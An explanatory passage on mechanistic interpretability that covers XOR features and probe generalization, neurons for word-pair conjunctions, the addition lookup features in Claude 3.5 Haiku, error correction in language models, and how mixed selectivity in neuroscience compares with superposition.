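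**One feature alters how the model computes another.** Language models move information between tokens with attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over earlier positions. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives the name 90% of its weight, nine times as much as everything else combined. If "not" also appears and the head scores it as highly as the name, the name's share falls to 9/19, or 47%.

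A single head of this kind would not make the XOR readable, because it would weaken has_alice without changing its direction. But many heads may carry the name, each writing to its own direction. If "not" weakens some of their outputs more than others, the direction of their sum changes, and the centred probe detects this change. Neurons that respond to both features could have a similar effect. This explanation predicts small XOR directions, which agrees with the principal components. It also predicts more XOR directions in models that have to compute many features with few components.

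Marks gave the most weight to the explanation that the probe combines many weak signals, though it did not satisfy him. Some conjunctions are useful for a model to compute, such as "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", which together identify a person. A probe can combine a feature for that conjunction with the two simpler features to read their XOR. A model is unlikely to have a feature for the conjunction of has_alice and has_not, but many of its other features might correlate slightly with that conjunction, beyond their correlations with has_alice and has_not alone. About 540 independent signals, each 55% accurate, would together be 99% accurate. Marks found it hard to see why so many features should correlate with an arbitrary conjunction. The explanation does fit the control, since shuffling destroys the useful features that the probe would have to combine.

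A model might compute XORs because later layers use them. Shah pointed out that a model may need the XOR of "not" with other features to handle negation. It is harder to imagine a use for the XOR of "true" and "banana". One participant suggested that early layers compute many combinations before it is clear which will be needed, and later layers select from them. If so, models compressed to remove unused computation should lose their seemingly useless XORs, and deleting these XORs from an ordinary model should make it worse at learning new tasks from examples in its input.

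| Explanation | After shuffling the weights | Salience of the XOR | XORs of three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonlinear layers | still present, perhaps too small to find | low | weaker than for pairs |
| One feature alters how the model computes another | weaker, if training made the features share components | low | weaker than for pairs |
| Many weak signals | absent | low | weaker than for pairs |
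| Deliberate computation | absent | high for useful XORs | only if useful |

Three-way XORs could help distinguish these explanations. Shah expected side effects to fade as more features are involved, and useful three-way XORs to be rare, so neither explanation implies an explosion in the number of XORs. Marks replied that the two-way XORs he studied were already useless. If the model computes those deliberately, it must have learned to combine features indiscriminately, and something must then stop it from combining the results again.

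A test of this would need a baseline of 87.5% on balanced data, not 75%. If a layer contains every pairwise interaction among three features but no three-way interaction, a linear probe can still classify their XOR correctly for seven of the eight combinations. Only higher accuracy would show that the layer combines all three. Marks's three features would not work even with this baseline, because the XOR of has_not and label is equivalent to whether the city and country match. Adding has_alice therefore gives the XOR of just two simple features, the name and the match.

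Different XORs may also have different explanations. has_alice XOR has_not is most plausibly a side effect of training, because it is useless, has low salience and did not survive shuffling. Deliberate computation is more plausible when one of the features is negation. Shah expected both to occur.

### Why a readable XOR could mislead a probe

Marks worried most about how XOR directions would affect probes trained for other purposes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect feature a, using texts in which an unrelated feature b is always off. In these texts, a XOR b always has the same value as a, so the probe uses the directions for both. If the researcher then applies the probe to texts in which b is on, a XOR b has the opposite value to a, and part of the probe points the wrong way.

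How much this matters depends on salience. Let A be +1 when a is on and −1 when it is off. Suppose that a moves the activations by ±α along one direction, and that the XOR moves them by ±γ along a perpendicular one. With the same amount of noise in every direction, logistic regression weights the two directions in proportion to α and γ. The probe's average score is then

A(α² + γ²) in training, with b off

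A(α² − γ²) in use, with b on

If the directions are equally salient, the second score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If a is twice as salient, the score keeps its sign and falls to 60% of its training value. The table gives the resulting accuracies with the noise set so that the probe is 98.7% accurate in training.

| Salience of the XOR relative to a (γ/α) | Accuracy with b off | Accuracy with b on |
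|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 1/4 | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| 1/2 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

Marks started from the case of equal salience and pointed out that real probes usually do better than that case predicts. Shah's reply corresponds to the upper rows, where simple features are much more salient than their XORs and a probe loses some confidence but still classifies most inputs correctly. The same reasoning explains the original dispute, since CCS removes the direction for the answer word, which sets α to zero and leaves only the XOR for the readout to use.

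Marks's own data contain both outcomes. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. This would be expected if the XOR of truth and the name has low salience and the XOR of truth and negation has high salience.

Simple features might have the advantage because they can be read out with smaller weights, as in Newgas's network for the universal AND. In the appendix to *Compressed Computation*, the readout weights on the network's four classes of neurons are no larger than 4 for a single feature but reach 13.3 for the XOR, and the XOR's weight vector is 2.4 times as long. Training with a penalty on squared weights would therefore favour the single feature, though a penalty on absolute weights can favour the XOR for some mixtures of neurons.

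Shah also disputed that the problem was new. If a feature never varies in training, a probe or a whole network may depend on it in ways that fail once it changes, and he regarded XORs as another case of misleading correlation. Marks thought XORs were different in practice, because a researcher can balance a dataset for a few suspicious features, such as whether a statement mentions China, but not for every boolean combination of the features the model represents.

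Poor generalization alone does not show that XORs are responsible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. But these inputs differ from shorter ones in many ways, and the models themselves also perform worse on them.

### Evidence from later probing studies

The best evidence since Marks's experiments comes from *Truth is Universal* (2024), which found that two directions explain why truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. The first direction points from false to true in all statements. The second does so in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones, so it is a direction for the XOR of truth and negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, as in the worked case.

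Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed these directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same kind of city statements as Marks. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

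In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers it generalized well. The two directions changed places over the same range:

| Layer | Truth-related variance along the XOR direction | Along the general truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| middle layers | declining | larger share |

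This agrees well with the argument about salience, since the probe gives reversed answers where the XOR is more salient and correct answers where truth is more salient. The result also explains why Marks saw poor transfer to negated statements, because layer 14 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B is at a similar relative depth to layer 12 here.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and that the model has not yet computed whether it is true. On a more specific reading, the early direction represents whether the city and country match. The model would then obtain truth as the XOR of this match and the presence of "not". This reading supports the claim that the model computes a particular XOR because the result is useful, but not the claim that models represent arbitrary XORs.

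Researchers can also measure directly how much one feature changes the direction of another. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) sorts a model's activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of three binary variables (context, response and outcome). It trains a decoder for a variable under some conditions and tests it under others. It also compares the variable's directions across conditions, which would be exactly parallel in an additive code. The study found that an abstract arrangement, in which decoders transfer between conditions, emerged selectively in sessions where the model made the inference that the task required. The strength of interactions between features may therefore depend on what the model is doing, as well as on which features a researcher chooses.

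Studies of ordinary conjunctions provide less evidence about XOR. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained truth probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues describe its generalization to these simple combinations as strong. But a linear probe can already classify AND and OR from an additive code. The study also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. If the three kinds of false conjunction are equally common, a probe that reads only one of the two statements has an AUROC of 0.83.

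Counting is a harder test, because "exactly one of two" is an XOR and longer lists require more complicated combinations. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and performance had already begun to fall with lists of three. If models represented the XORs of all their features, and the XORs of those XORs, a linear probe could read the truth of such a statement from the facts about the individual cities. The result counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, although they did not check that each of those facts was readable where they placed the probe.

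## Neurons and learned features that respond to conjunctions

A probe can find only the combinations that a researcher chooses to test. Researchers also find conjunctions by examining what a model's neurons respond to, or what directions that an algorithm has learned from its activations respond to. Behaviour alone shows that language models act on some conjunctions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. This refusal requires an interaction somewhere in the model, even if only in the final choice between complying and refusing, but it does not show that conjunctions share neurons.

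Evidence for computation in superposition has to establish four things:

1. The response is a conjunction. It is strong when both features are on and weak when only one is, so the interaction term is not zero.
2. The neurons are shared, so those that produce this conjunction also help to produce unrelated ones.
3. There are more outputs than neurons, meaning that the layer makes more new combinations separately readable than it has neurons.
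4. The model uses the result. Changing the signal for the conjunction changes the model's predictions in the expected way.

A wide enough random layer meets the first three conditions even if the model doesn't use its outputs. A layer with a separate AND neuron for each useful pair can meet the first and last conditions. The strict definition also requires the inputs to be in superposition.

### Neurons for pairs of words

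Many phrases mean something that their separate words do not. "Social security", for example, reaches a language model as two tokens that the model has to combine. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 such pairs, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". They studied seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

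They used a sparse probe, a linear classifier restricted to at most k neurons. With k = 1, it measures how well a single neuron detects a word pair. For each pair, they collected up to 2,000 snippets of text that ended in the pair, 4,000 that ended in the first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 that ended in the second word preceded by a different one. The probe used the activations at the last token to try to identify the snippets with the full pair.

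For every pair, many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. In the smallest model, a neuron that picked out "prime factors" also responded to the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words starting with "Schönhe", so a researcher looking only at those 20 would probably have missed both phrases.

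Small groups of neurons did much better on the wider text. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word alone. Each neuron also responded to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but their summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The researchers give examples for all 21 pairs from the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model.

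A neuron can pass the original test without any interaction between the two words. The snippets cover only three of the four cells, and a neuron that adds its responses to the two words, giving 1, 1 and 2, would also pass. The better evidence is that the "social security" neurons mostly did not respond to either word alone. If a neuron outputs nothing in three of the cells, its whole response in the fourth comes from the interaction.

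Leaving out a cell can also make a neuron look like it detects a conjunction when it doesn't. Another neuron detects the programming language Go. It responded to "return" and other tokens in Go programs, but not to "return" in other languages. If only "return" had been tested, the neuron would have looked like an AND of the word and the language.

The first layer of neurons in a Pythia model takes only the current token as input, so neurons can respond to word pairs only from the second layer onward. Second-layer neurons either compute the conjunction themselves or receive it from the attention heads that bring in the previous word. Their inputs are certainly in superposition, since the 1-billion-parameter model represents a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in only 2,048 dimensions.

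### Why summing three neurons isolates one pair

Suppose that each of three neurons outputs 1 for "social security" and for a random 1% of all other word pairs, and 0 for the rest. If the three random sets are independent, the probability that all three neurons respond to a given wrong pair is 0.01³, or one in a million. A threshold between 2 and 3 on the sum of their outputs excludes every pair that doesn't activate all three.

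A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so three such neurons still could not distinguish the target from about 2,500 other pairs. With five neurons, that number would fall to 0.25 on average. Most possible pairs never occur in real text, which may be why three neurons were enough.

The sum separates the target from other inputs only if the neurons respond to different wrong pairs and no single response is too strong. A neuron that outputs 4 for an unrelated phrase would alone exceed the target's total of 3. Since individual neurons did respond more strongly to other inputs than to "social security", the near-perfect separation implies that few of those responses were large enough to exceed the three neurons' combined response to "social security".

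Word pairs are an unusually easy case because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never interfere by being on at once. In the random universal-AND layer, this corresponds to having only two features on, the previous word and the current one, and the readout for the correct pair then has no error. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that a threshold easily distinguishes a strong response from a weak one, but that getting the right answer is much harder when two overlapping features are on together.

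Properties of a whole passage, such as its language or subject, can occur together more freely. For several of these properties, including French text, probing found middle-layer neurons that seemed to respond only to that property. The result for word pairs may not extend to a conjunction like "bank" in a passage about rivers, which combines a word with a property of the passage.

### What the word-pair neurons leave open

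Three neurons can also identify a combination if each represents one part of it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect a living female soccer player from one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "soccer". This explanation does not fit "social security" well, because each of the three neurons for that phrase already distinguishes it from its separate words.

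A rotated basis is a harder explanation to rule out. If feature directions don't line up with individual neurons, a probe needs several neurons to read one feature even without superposition. To test for this, the researchers multiplied the activations by random matrices and compared the 50 most predictive neurons with the 50 most predictive directions in each random basis. The neurons detected the word pairs better, which would not happen if the layer had mixed its features thoroughly across all the neurons.

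The comparison does not rule out mixing within small groups. Suppose that three neurons respond to three word pairs as follows.

| Word pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron responds to two unrelated pairs, so no neuron identifies a pair on its own. But (neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3)/2 is exactly 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and similar combinations recover B and C. The pairs share neurons, but the layer still has only as many outputs as neurons. A layer built from many such groups would also do better in its own basis than in a random one.

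Deciding between the two requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. The study covered 21 word pairs, while each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue from general knowledge that the true number of features is far larger. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that, and most names span several tokens. This argument makes superposition likely, but it applies to a whole model, and nobody measured how many names a single layer can distinguish.

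The weights provide some indirect support. In the first quarter of the layers, neurons tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Both would be expected if many mutually exclusive features were packed into few dimensions. If n features lie evenly spaced on a circle and a separate ReLU recovers each one, five features need vectors of length 1.2 and biases of −0.45, but a hundred need vectors of length 22.5 and biases of about −506, because neighbouring directions are much closer together. However, this construction gives every feature its own output neuron, so it explains crowded inputs better than shared output neurons.

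There is also no evidence yet that the models use these particular sums. The researchers ran ablation experiments, setting a neuron's output to zero, but only on other kinds of neurons. Removing a French-text neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. Removing single neurons associated with facts about people had very little effect. Ablation would also be a poor way to test a single word pair, since removing a shared neuron disturbs every pair that depends on it. A better test would change the combined signal of the three neurons and check whether only predictions about social security change.

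The word-pair neurons are therefore good evidence for conjunctions and for neurons shared between them. There are plausibly more outputs than neurons, but the outputs have not been counted, and whether the model uses them has not been tested.

### From neurons to learned features

If a conjunction is spread across several neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the group without knowing the conjunction in advance. One way is dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions such that a few of them add up to the activations on any one input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network has a wide hidden layer of ReLU units and learns to reconstruct the model's activations while a penalty keeps most of those units at zero.

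The largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had 34 million learned features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, so it was not simply an AND of the three words in the name. Someone who saw only its responses to English text might easily have mistaken it for a conjunction of words.

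The researchers choose the number of units in such a dictionary, so that number does not measure how many features the layer computes. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the units never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Each unit also has its own ReLU, so it can compute the AND of features that the model itself only adds together.

Some directions are also harder to read than others. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices of output directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, with between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. Even with the best linear readout, every matrix had more leakage between directions than a random code of the same shape, by up to 20%. As the number of active features rose, there came a point where no affine readout could reliably recover at least one feature. Every matrix reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than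 the random code. Autoencoders trained in the same way on an untrained model came much closer to the random code, so the extra leakage reflects what the model learned. These results are worst cases for storage, but they are a reason not to treat every learned direction as a separate usable output.

### An addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can trace how a model computes something by replacing its layers of neurons with learned features. These features predict each layer's output from its input, and few enough are active at once that a person can follow which ones activate which. In 2025, researchers used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems with operands from 0 to 99, which makes it easy to see whether a feature depends on one operand, on both or on the sum.

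The model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately.

| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the operands | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | one is near 30, the other near 59 |
| Lookup features | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 |
| Features of the sum | the sum ends in 5 | the sum is near 92 |

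Further features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model outputs 95.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is a conjunction, and it acts as an entry in an addition table. The model needs entries of this kind because it cannot get from separate digits to the last digit of the sum with a single threshold. Suppose that one unit adds a contribution from each operand's last digit and then applies a ReLU. Before the ReLU, its inputs u for different digit pairs obey the parallelogram rule:

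u(6, 9) + u(7, 8) = u(6, 8) + u(7, 9)

If the unit is active for 6+9 and 7+8, which both end in 5, at least one term on the right must be positive. The unit therefore also responds to 6+8 or 7+9, which end in 4 and 6. Computing features for individual digit pairs first avoids the problem, because a later feature can add up all the pairs whose sums end in 5. In binary, the last digit of a sum is the XOR of the operands' last digits, so this is a larger version of the problem that an additive code has with XOR.

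To test this mechanism, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time and observed the effects on the rest. Reversing the feature for either operand's last digit suppressed the lookup feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6+6 would suggest, so the pattern was not exact.

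The same lookup feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volumes date from about 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence that the model uses the feature than an ablation would be, because the last digit changed to match the new conjunction.

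The model can also use an intermediate result without outputting it. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9 by default. But together with features for the type of expression, they activate later features that lead to 27.

The method's learned features only approximate the model's computation. When the researchers applied the same perturbations to the replacement and the original model, the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The method also takes the attention heads' weights as given, so it does not explain how the model selects the numbers to add. In the *Polymer* example, it does not show how the model recognizes that the volume number and the journal's founding date belong together.

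The addition features complement the word-pair neurons on the four conditions. They are clearly conjunctions, and the swap shows that the model uses them. But a learned feature may combine the outputs of many neurons, and the experiments did not show which neurons produce the entry for 6 and 9 or what else those neurons do. The addition table also does not require superposition, because it has only 100 entries for ordered pairs of digits, and a large model could easily give each one its own neurons.

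### Plateaus and error correction

Another kind of evidence concerns the error correction that computation in superposition should require over several layers. The constructions for deep circuits rely on flat regions that absorb small errors, and Heimersheim and Mendel reported similar regions, called activation plateaus, in language models. Small changes to the activations on ordinary text barely affect later layers, and the effect becomes large only when the change exceeds a certain size.

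A plateau alone does not indicate superposition, because a network with a separate neuron for every feature could also be insensitive to small errors. The theory predicts more specifically that later layers should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of several, because error correction has to remove interference and preserve features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

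They took 30 short snippets of web text and rotated the activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length. They measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer and recorded the angle at which this distance crossed a threshold. To get directions that are likely to be features, they took the difference in activations between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged it over at least 30 pairs. They obtained directions for wealth, sentiment, verb tense and various languages in the same way.

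For each pair of directions, they found the threshold for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two. Let x be the part of the change along the first direction, divided by the amount needed to cross the threshold along that direction alone, and let y be the same for the second. They fitted the mixtures that just reach the threshold with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the response depends on a sum of squares, as it would if the later layers were linear. It has at most d perpendicular axes in d dimensions, so it cannot single out the larger number of feature directions that superposition requires. If p is greater than 2, a change that mixes several feature directions must be larger than a change along a single one to have the same effect.

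For the directions from matched sentences, p was about 2.3 across the six models and 2.40 for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. It was about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which the activations vary most. Values were above 2 but below those for matched sentences for two other sets of likely features, one from a sparse autoencoder and one from an algorithm that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. The second set is weaker evidence because selecting the most sensitive directions tends to produce ones that are more sensitive than their mixtures.

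The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2.3, that is only 5%, compared with 41% if later layers responded only to the larger of the two parts. Imprecise directions may partly explain why the effect is so small. In a toy model with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that p was above 2 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

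A value of p above 2 for one pair of directions could also arise because the effects of the two changes partly cancel in later layers, which reduces the effect of a mixture even when the response is a sum of squares. A cosine similarity of −0.11 between the two effects is enough to make an even mixture behave as if p were 2.4. But the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the effects should reinforce each other, pushing p below 2, about as often as they cancel. Cancellation therefore cannot easily explain values that are consistently above 2 for likely features and close to 2 for the controls.

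The result makes error correction in language models more plausible but does not directly establish any of the four conditions. Wealth and gender are separate properties, and when the researchers steered a model along both directions at once, it produced feminine-coded text about poverty, as simple addition would predict. Comparing directions in pairs also does not show how many there are or which neurons they share. The same method could test a conjunction more directly by using the interaction vector for a pair such as "social security", calculated from text in all four cells, as one of the directions.

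## Is this the mixed selectivity known from neuroscience?

Neuroscientists found neurons that respond to several unrelated things before anyone looked for them in language models. Many of these neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and following rules. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after learning two or three tasks. They conclude that many neurons do more than one thing and behave differently in different contexts, which they call mixed selectivity.

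The argument for superposition also starts from a shortage of neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one topic that neuroscience shares with interpretability. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically gives rise to mixed selectivity. But neurons can mix variables in two ways, only one of which produces conjunctions.

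### Three kinds of selectivity

A neuron has *pure selectivity* if its response depends on only one of the variables. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if it responds to two variables and their effects add. It has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if the effects do not add, meaning the interaction term is not zero. The table gives an example of each, in spikes per second.

| Selectivity | Neither on | a only | b only | Both on | Interaction term |
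|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Experimenters sort real neurons in much the same way. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, for example, fits each neuron's firing rate with a sum of two effects, one for each variable, and then compares this fit with one that includes an interaction term.

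Whether a neuron counts as having mixed selectivity depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. In Marks's statements about cities, a neuron that detects whether the city and country match has pure selectivity for the match, but nonlinear mixed selectivity for negation and truth, because the match is their XOR. The classification also depends on the scale of measurement. If a neuron's responses to the four combinations of two binary variables are 1, 2, 2 and 4, the interaction term is 1, but the logarithms of the responses add exactly. An interaction may therefore only reflect how the neuron converts its input into spikes.

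The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that linear mixing appears only marginally in recordings and lacks the advantages of nonlinear mixing. Those advantages come from the geometry of the whole population's activity.

### How an interaction adds a dimension

An additive code places the four combinations of a and b at the corners of a two-dimensional parallelogram. Adding neurons that mix a and b in other proportions changes the parallelogram's shape but keeps all four corners in one plane. Four conditions can be divided into a "yes" group and a "no" group in 16 ways, if either group may be empty. A linear readout of the parallelogram can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite.

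An interaction I moves the corner where both features are on from h₀ + φ + ψ to h₀ + φ + ψ + I. If I points out of the plane, the four points form a pyramid with a triangular base, which has three dimensions. A linear readout can then return any four values t. Its constant sets the value for "neither", and its weights r only have to satisfy

r·φ = t(a only) − t(neither)

r·ψ = t(b only) − t(neither)

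r·I = t(both) − t(a only) − t(b only) + t(neither)

The directions φ, ψ and I are independent, so some r satisfies all three equations, and all 16 divisions are now readable. For XOR, the right-hand sides are 1, 1 and −2.

This requires at least three neurons, and their interactions must differ enough for I to lie outside the plane. If instead I = −φ − ψ, the activity with both features on is the same as with neither, so XOR becomes readable but AND does not.

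The benefit of interactions grows quickly with the number of variables. A code with every interaction makes all the divisions in the third column readable, while an additive code makes only those in the fourth column readable.

| Binary variables | Conditions | Possible divisions | Readable from an additive code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |

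### The monkeys' memory task

In 2013, neuroscientists measured this advantage in recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other, with a delay after each, and had to remember the objects and their order. In recognition blocks, it then saw another sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

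The researchers analysed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, many of which had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of ways a linear classifier could divide the 24 conditions. There are 2²⁴ possible divisions, or about 16.8 million. A division counted as readable if the classifier gave the right output on held-out trials. The researchers estimated the number N of readable divisions and calculated the dimensionality as log₂ N.

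If every division is readable, this formula gives 24. That is one more than the 23 dimensions that 24 points can span, because the classifier's constant acts as an extra dimension. Below this maximum, the formula is approximate. In the four-condition example, the additive code has 14 readable divisions, so the formula gives 3.8, but the code has only three dimensions, counting the constant.

During the delay after the second object, the dimensionality came close to 24 as the researchers included more neurons. For populations larger than 237, they created extra neurons by swapping the object labels on recorded responses, after checking that this did not add artificial dimensions. Simulated control neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise reached fewer than 8 dimensions. Adding separate effects allows at most 8, with one for the type of task, three for the first object, three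 for the second and one for the constant. Neurons with linear mixed selectivity would have the same limit, since they only recombine these effects.

A population could also reach the maximum dimensionality if each neuron responded in just one condition. The researchers ruled this out because most neurons responded in many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

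They also tested whether the population carries information that no single neuron shows on average. For each neuron, they added noise that made its average response the same in recognition and recall blocks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A linear classifier could still identify the type of task. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the monkey saw more objects.

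The geometry explains this rise. If every neuron has the same average activity in the two types of block, so does any linear readout, which must then be wrong in at least one condition but can be right in all the others. With n equally common conditions, the highest possible accuracy is therefore 1 − 1/n. This is 1/2 before the first object (two conditions), 7/8 after it (eight conditions), and 23/24 after the second (24 conditions). It is 75% for reading XOR from an additive code with four conditions.

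The dimensionality also fell significantly when the monkeys made errors. This analysis used only recall trials, which have 12 conditions, and the 121 neurons with enough data from error trials. On correct trials, the dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12. A classifier could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The gap in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response, but almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead.

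*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice, using a task in which the XOR of two cues determined the direction of the reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice needed this XOR to choose correctly, so the result connects an interaction to behaviour more directly than the monkeys' overall dimensionality does. Both findings are still correlations, because neither experiment weakened the interactions to see whether errors followed.

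### The same test on artificial networks

A linear superposed code only adds feature directions, so its polysemantic neurons have only linear mixed selectivity, however much the directions overlap. Liu and colleagues define superposition this way, so their remark about mixed selectivity is correct for linear mixed selectivity.

Such a code also compresses many features into fewer dimensions, whereas in the monkeys interactions expanded three task variables into about 24 dimensions.

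By contrast, a neuron in the 0/1 construction for the universal AND acts as an AND gate for any two of its features when its other features are off. It therefore has nonlinear mixed selectivity for every pair of its features, or about 1,250 pairs in the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, and it is also a component of computation in superposition.

This classification changes with the input, because the neuron simply adds the two features when a third is on. In the network Newgas trained, it also depends on the pair of features, because each neuron adds some pairs and shows an interaction between others. An experiment that varied only two features could therefore classify the same neuron differently depending on which two it varied and which other features were on.

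A universal-AND layer would fail the test that the monkeys' neurons nearly passed. If at most two of 1,000 features are on, there are 500,501 possible inputs. The layer would need 500,500 dimensions to make every division of them readable, but it has only 10,000 neurons. It makes only 499,500 divisions readable, each separating one pair of active features from all other inputs. This is much easier because the readout for one pair only has to work despite interference from the others. An arbitrary division may group hundreds of thousands of inputs together, and a readout that added up their signals would also add up their interference.

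In both fields, it is hard to show that learning produced the interactions. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* tested a reservoir, a model in which neurons have fixed random connections and only the readout learns. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, 99.9% of the neurons showed an interaction between two task variables. Like the theorem about random layers, this result suggests that interactions are weak evidence that a system learned to compute any particular conjunction.

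### Few variables or many features

The monkey experiment and the theory of superposition also count different things.

| | Monkey experiment | Computation in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the neurons represent | three variables | many features |
| State on a given trial or input | every variable has a value | nearly every feature is off |
| Number of neurons | many more than variables | fewer than the new features |
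| Quantity of interest | dimensions across conditions | recoverable features per dimension |
| Main obstacle | neural noise | interference from other features |

Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover, for a given distribution of inputs and permitted error. The 120° code stores three features in two dimensions, so it scores 1.5 with a ReLU decoder and one feature on at a time. The activity in the monkey experiment, including every interaction, has at most 23 independent components across 237 neurons, or about 0.1 per neuron. The experiment therefore shows a lot of nonlinear mixing but no superposition.

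The prefrontal cortex may still use superposition. A monkey's brain represents far more than the three variables that the experimenters controlled, and most of the things a neuron might respond to are absent at any given moment. The argument by Fusi and colleagues about running out of neurons concerns this larger set of tasks, and it makes it plausible that features share neurons. But 24 experimental conditions are too few to determine how many features do.

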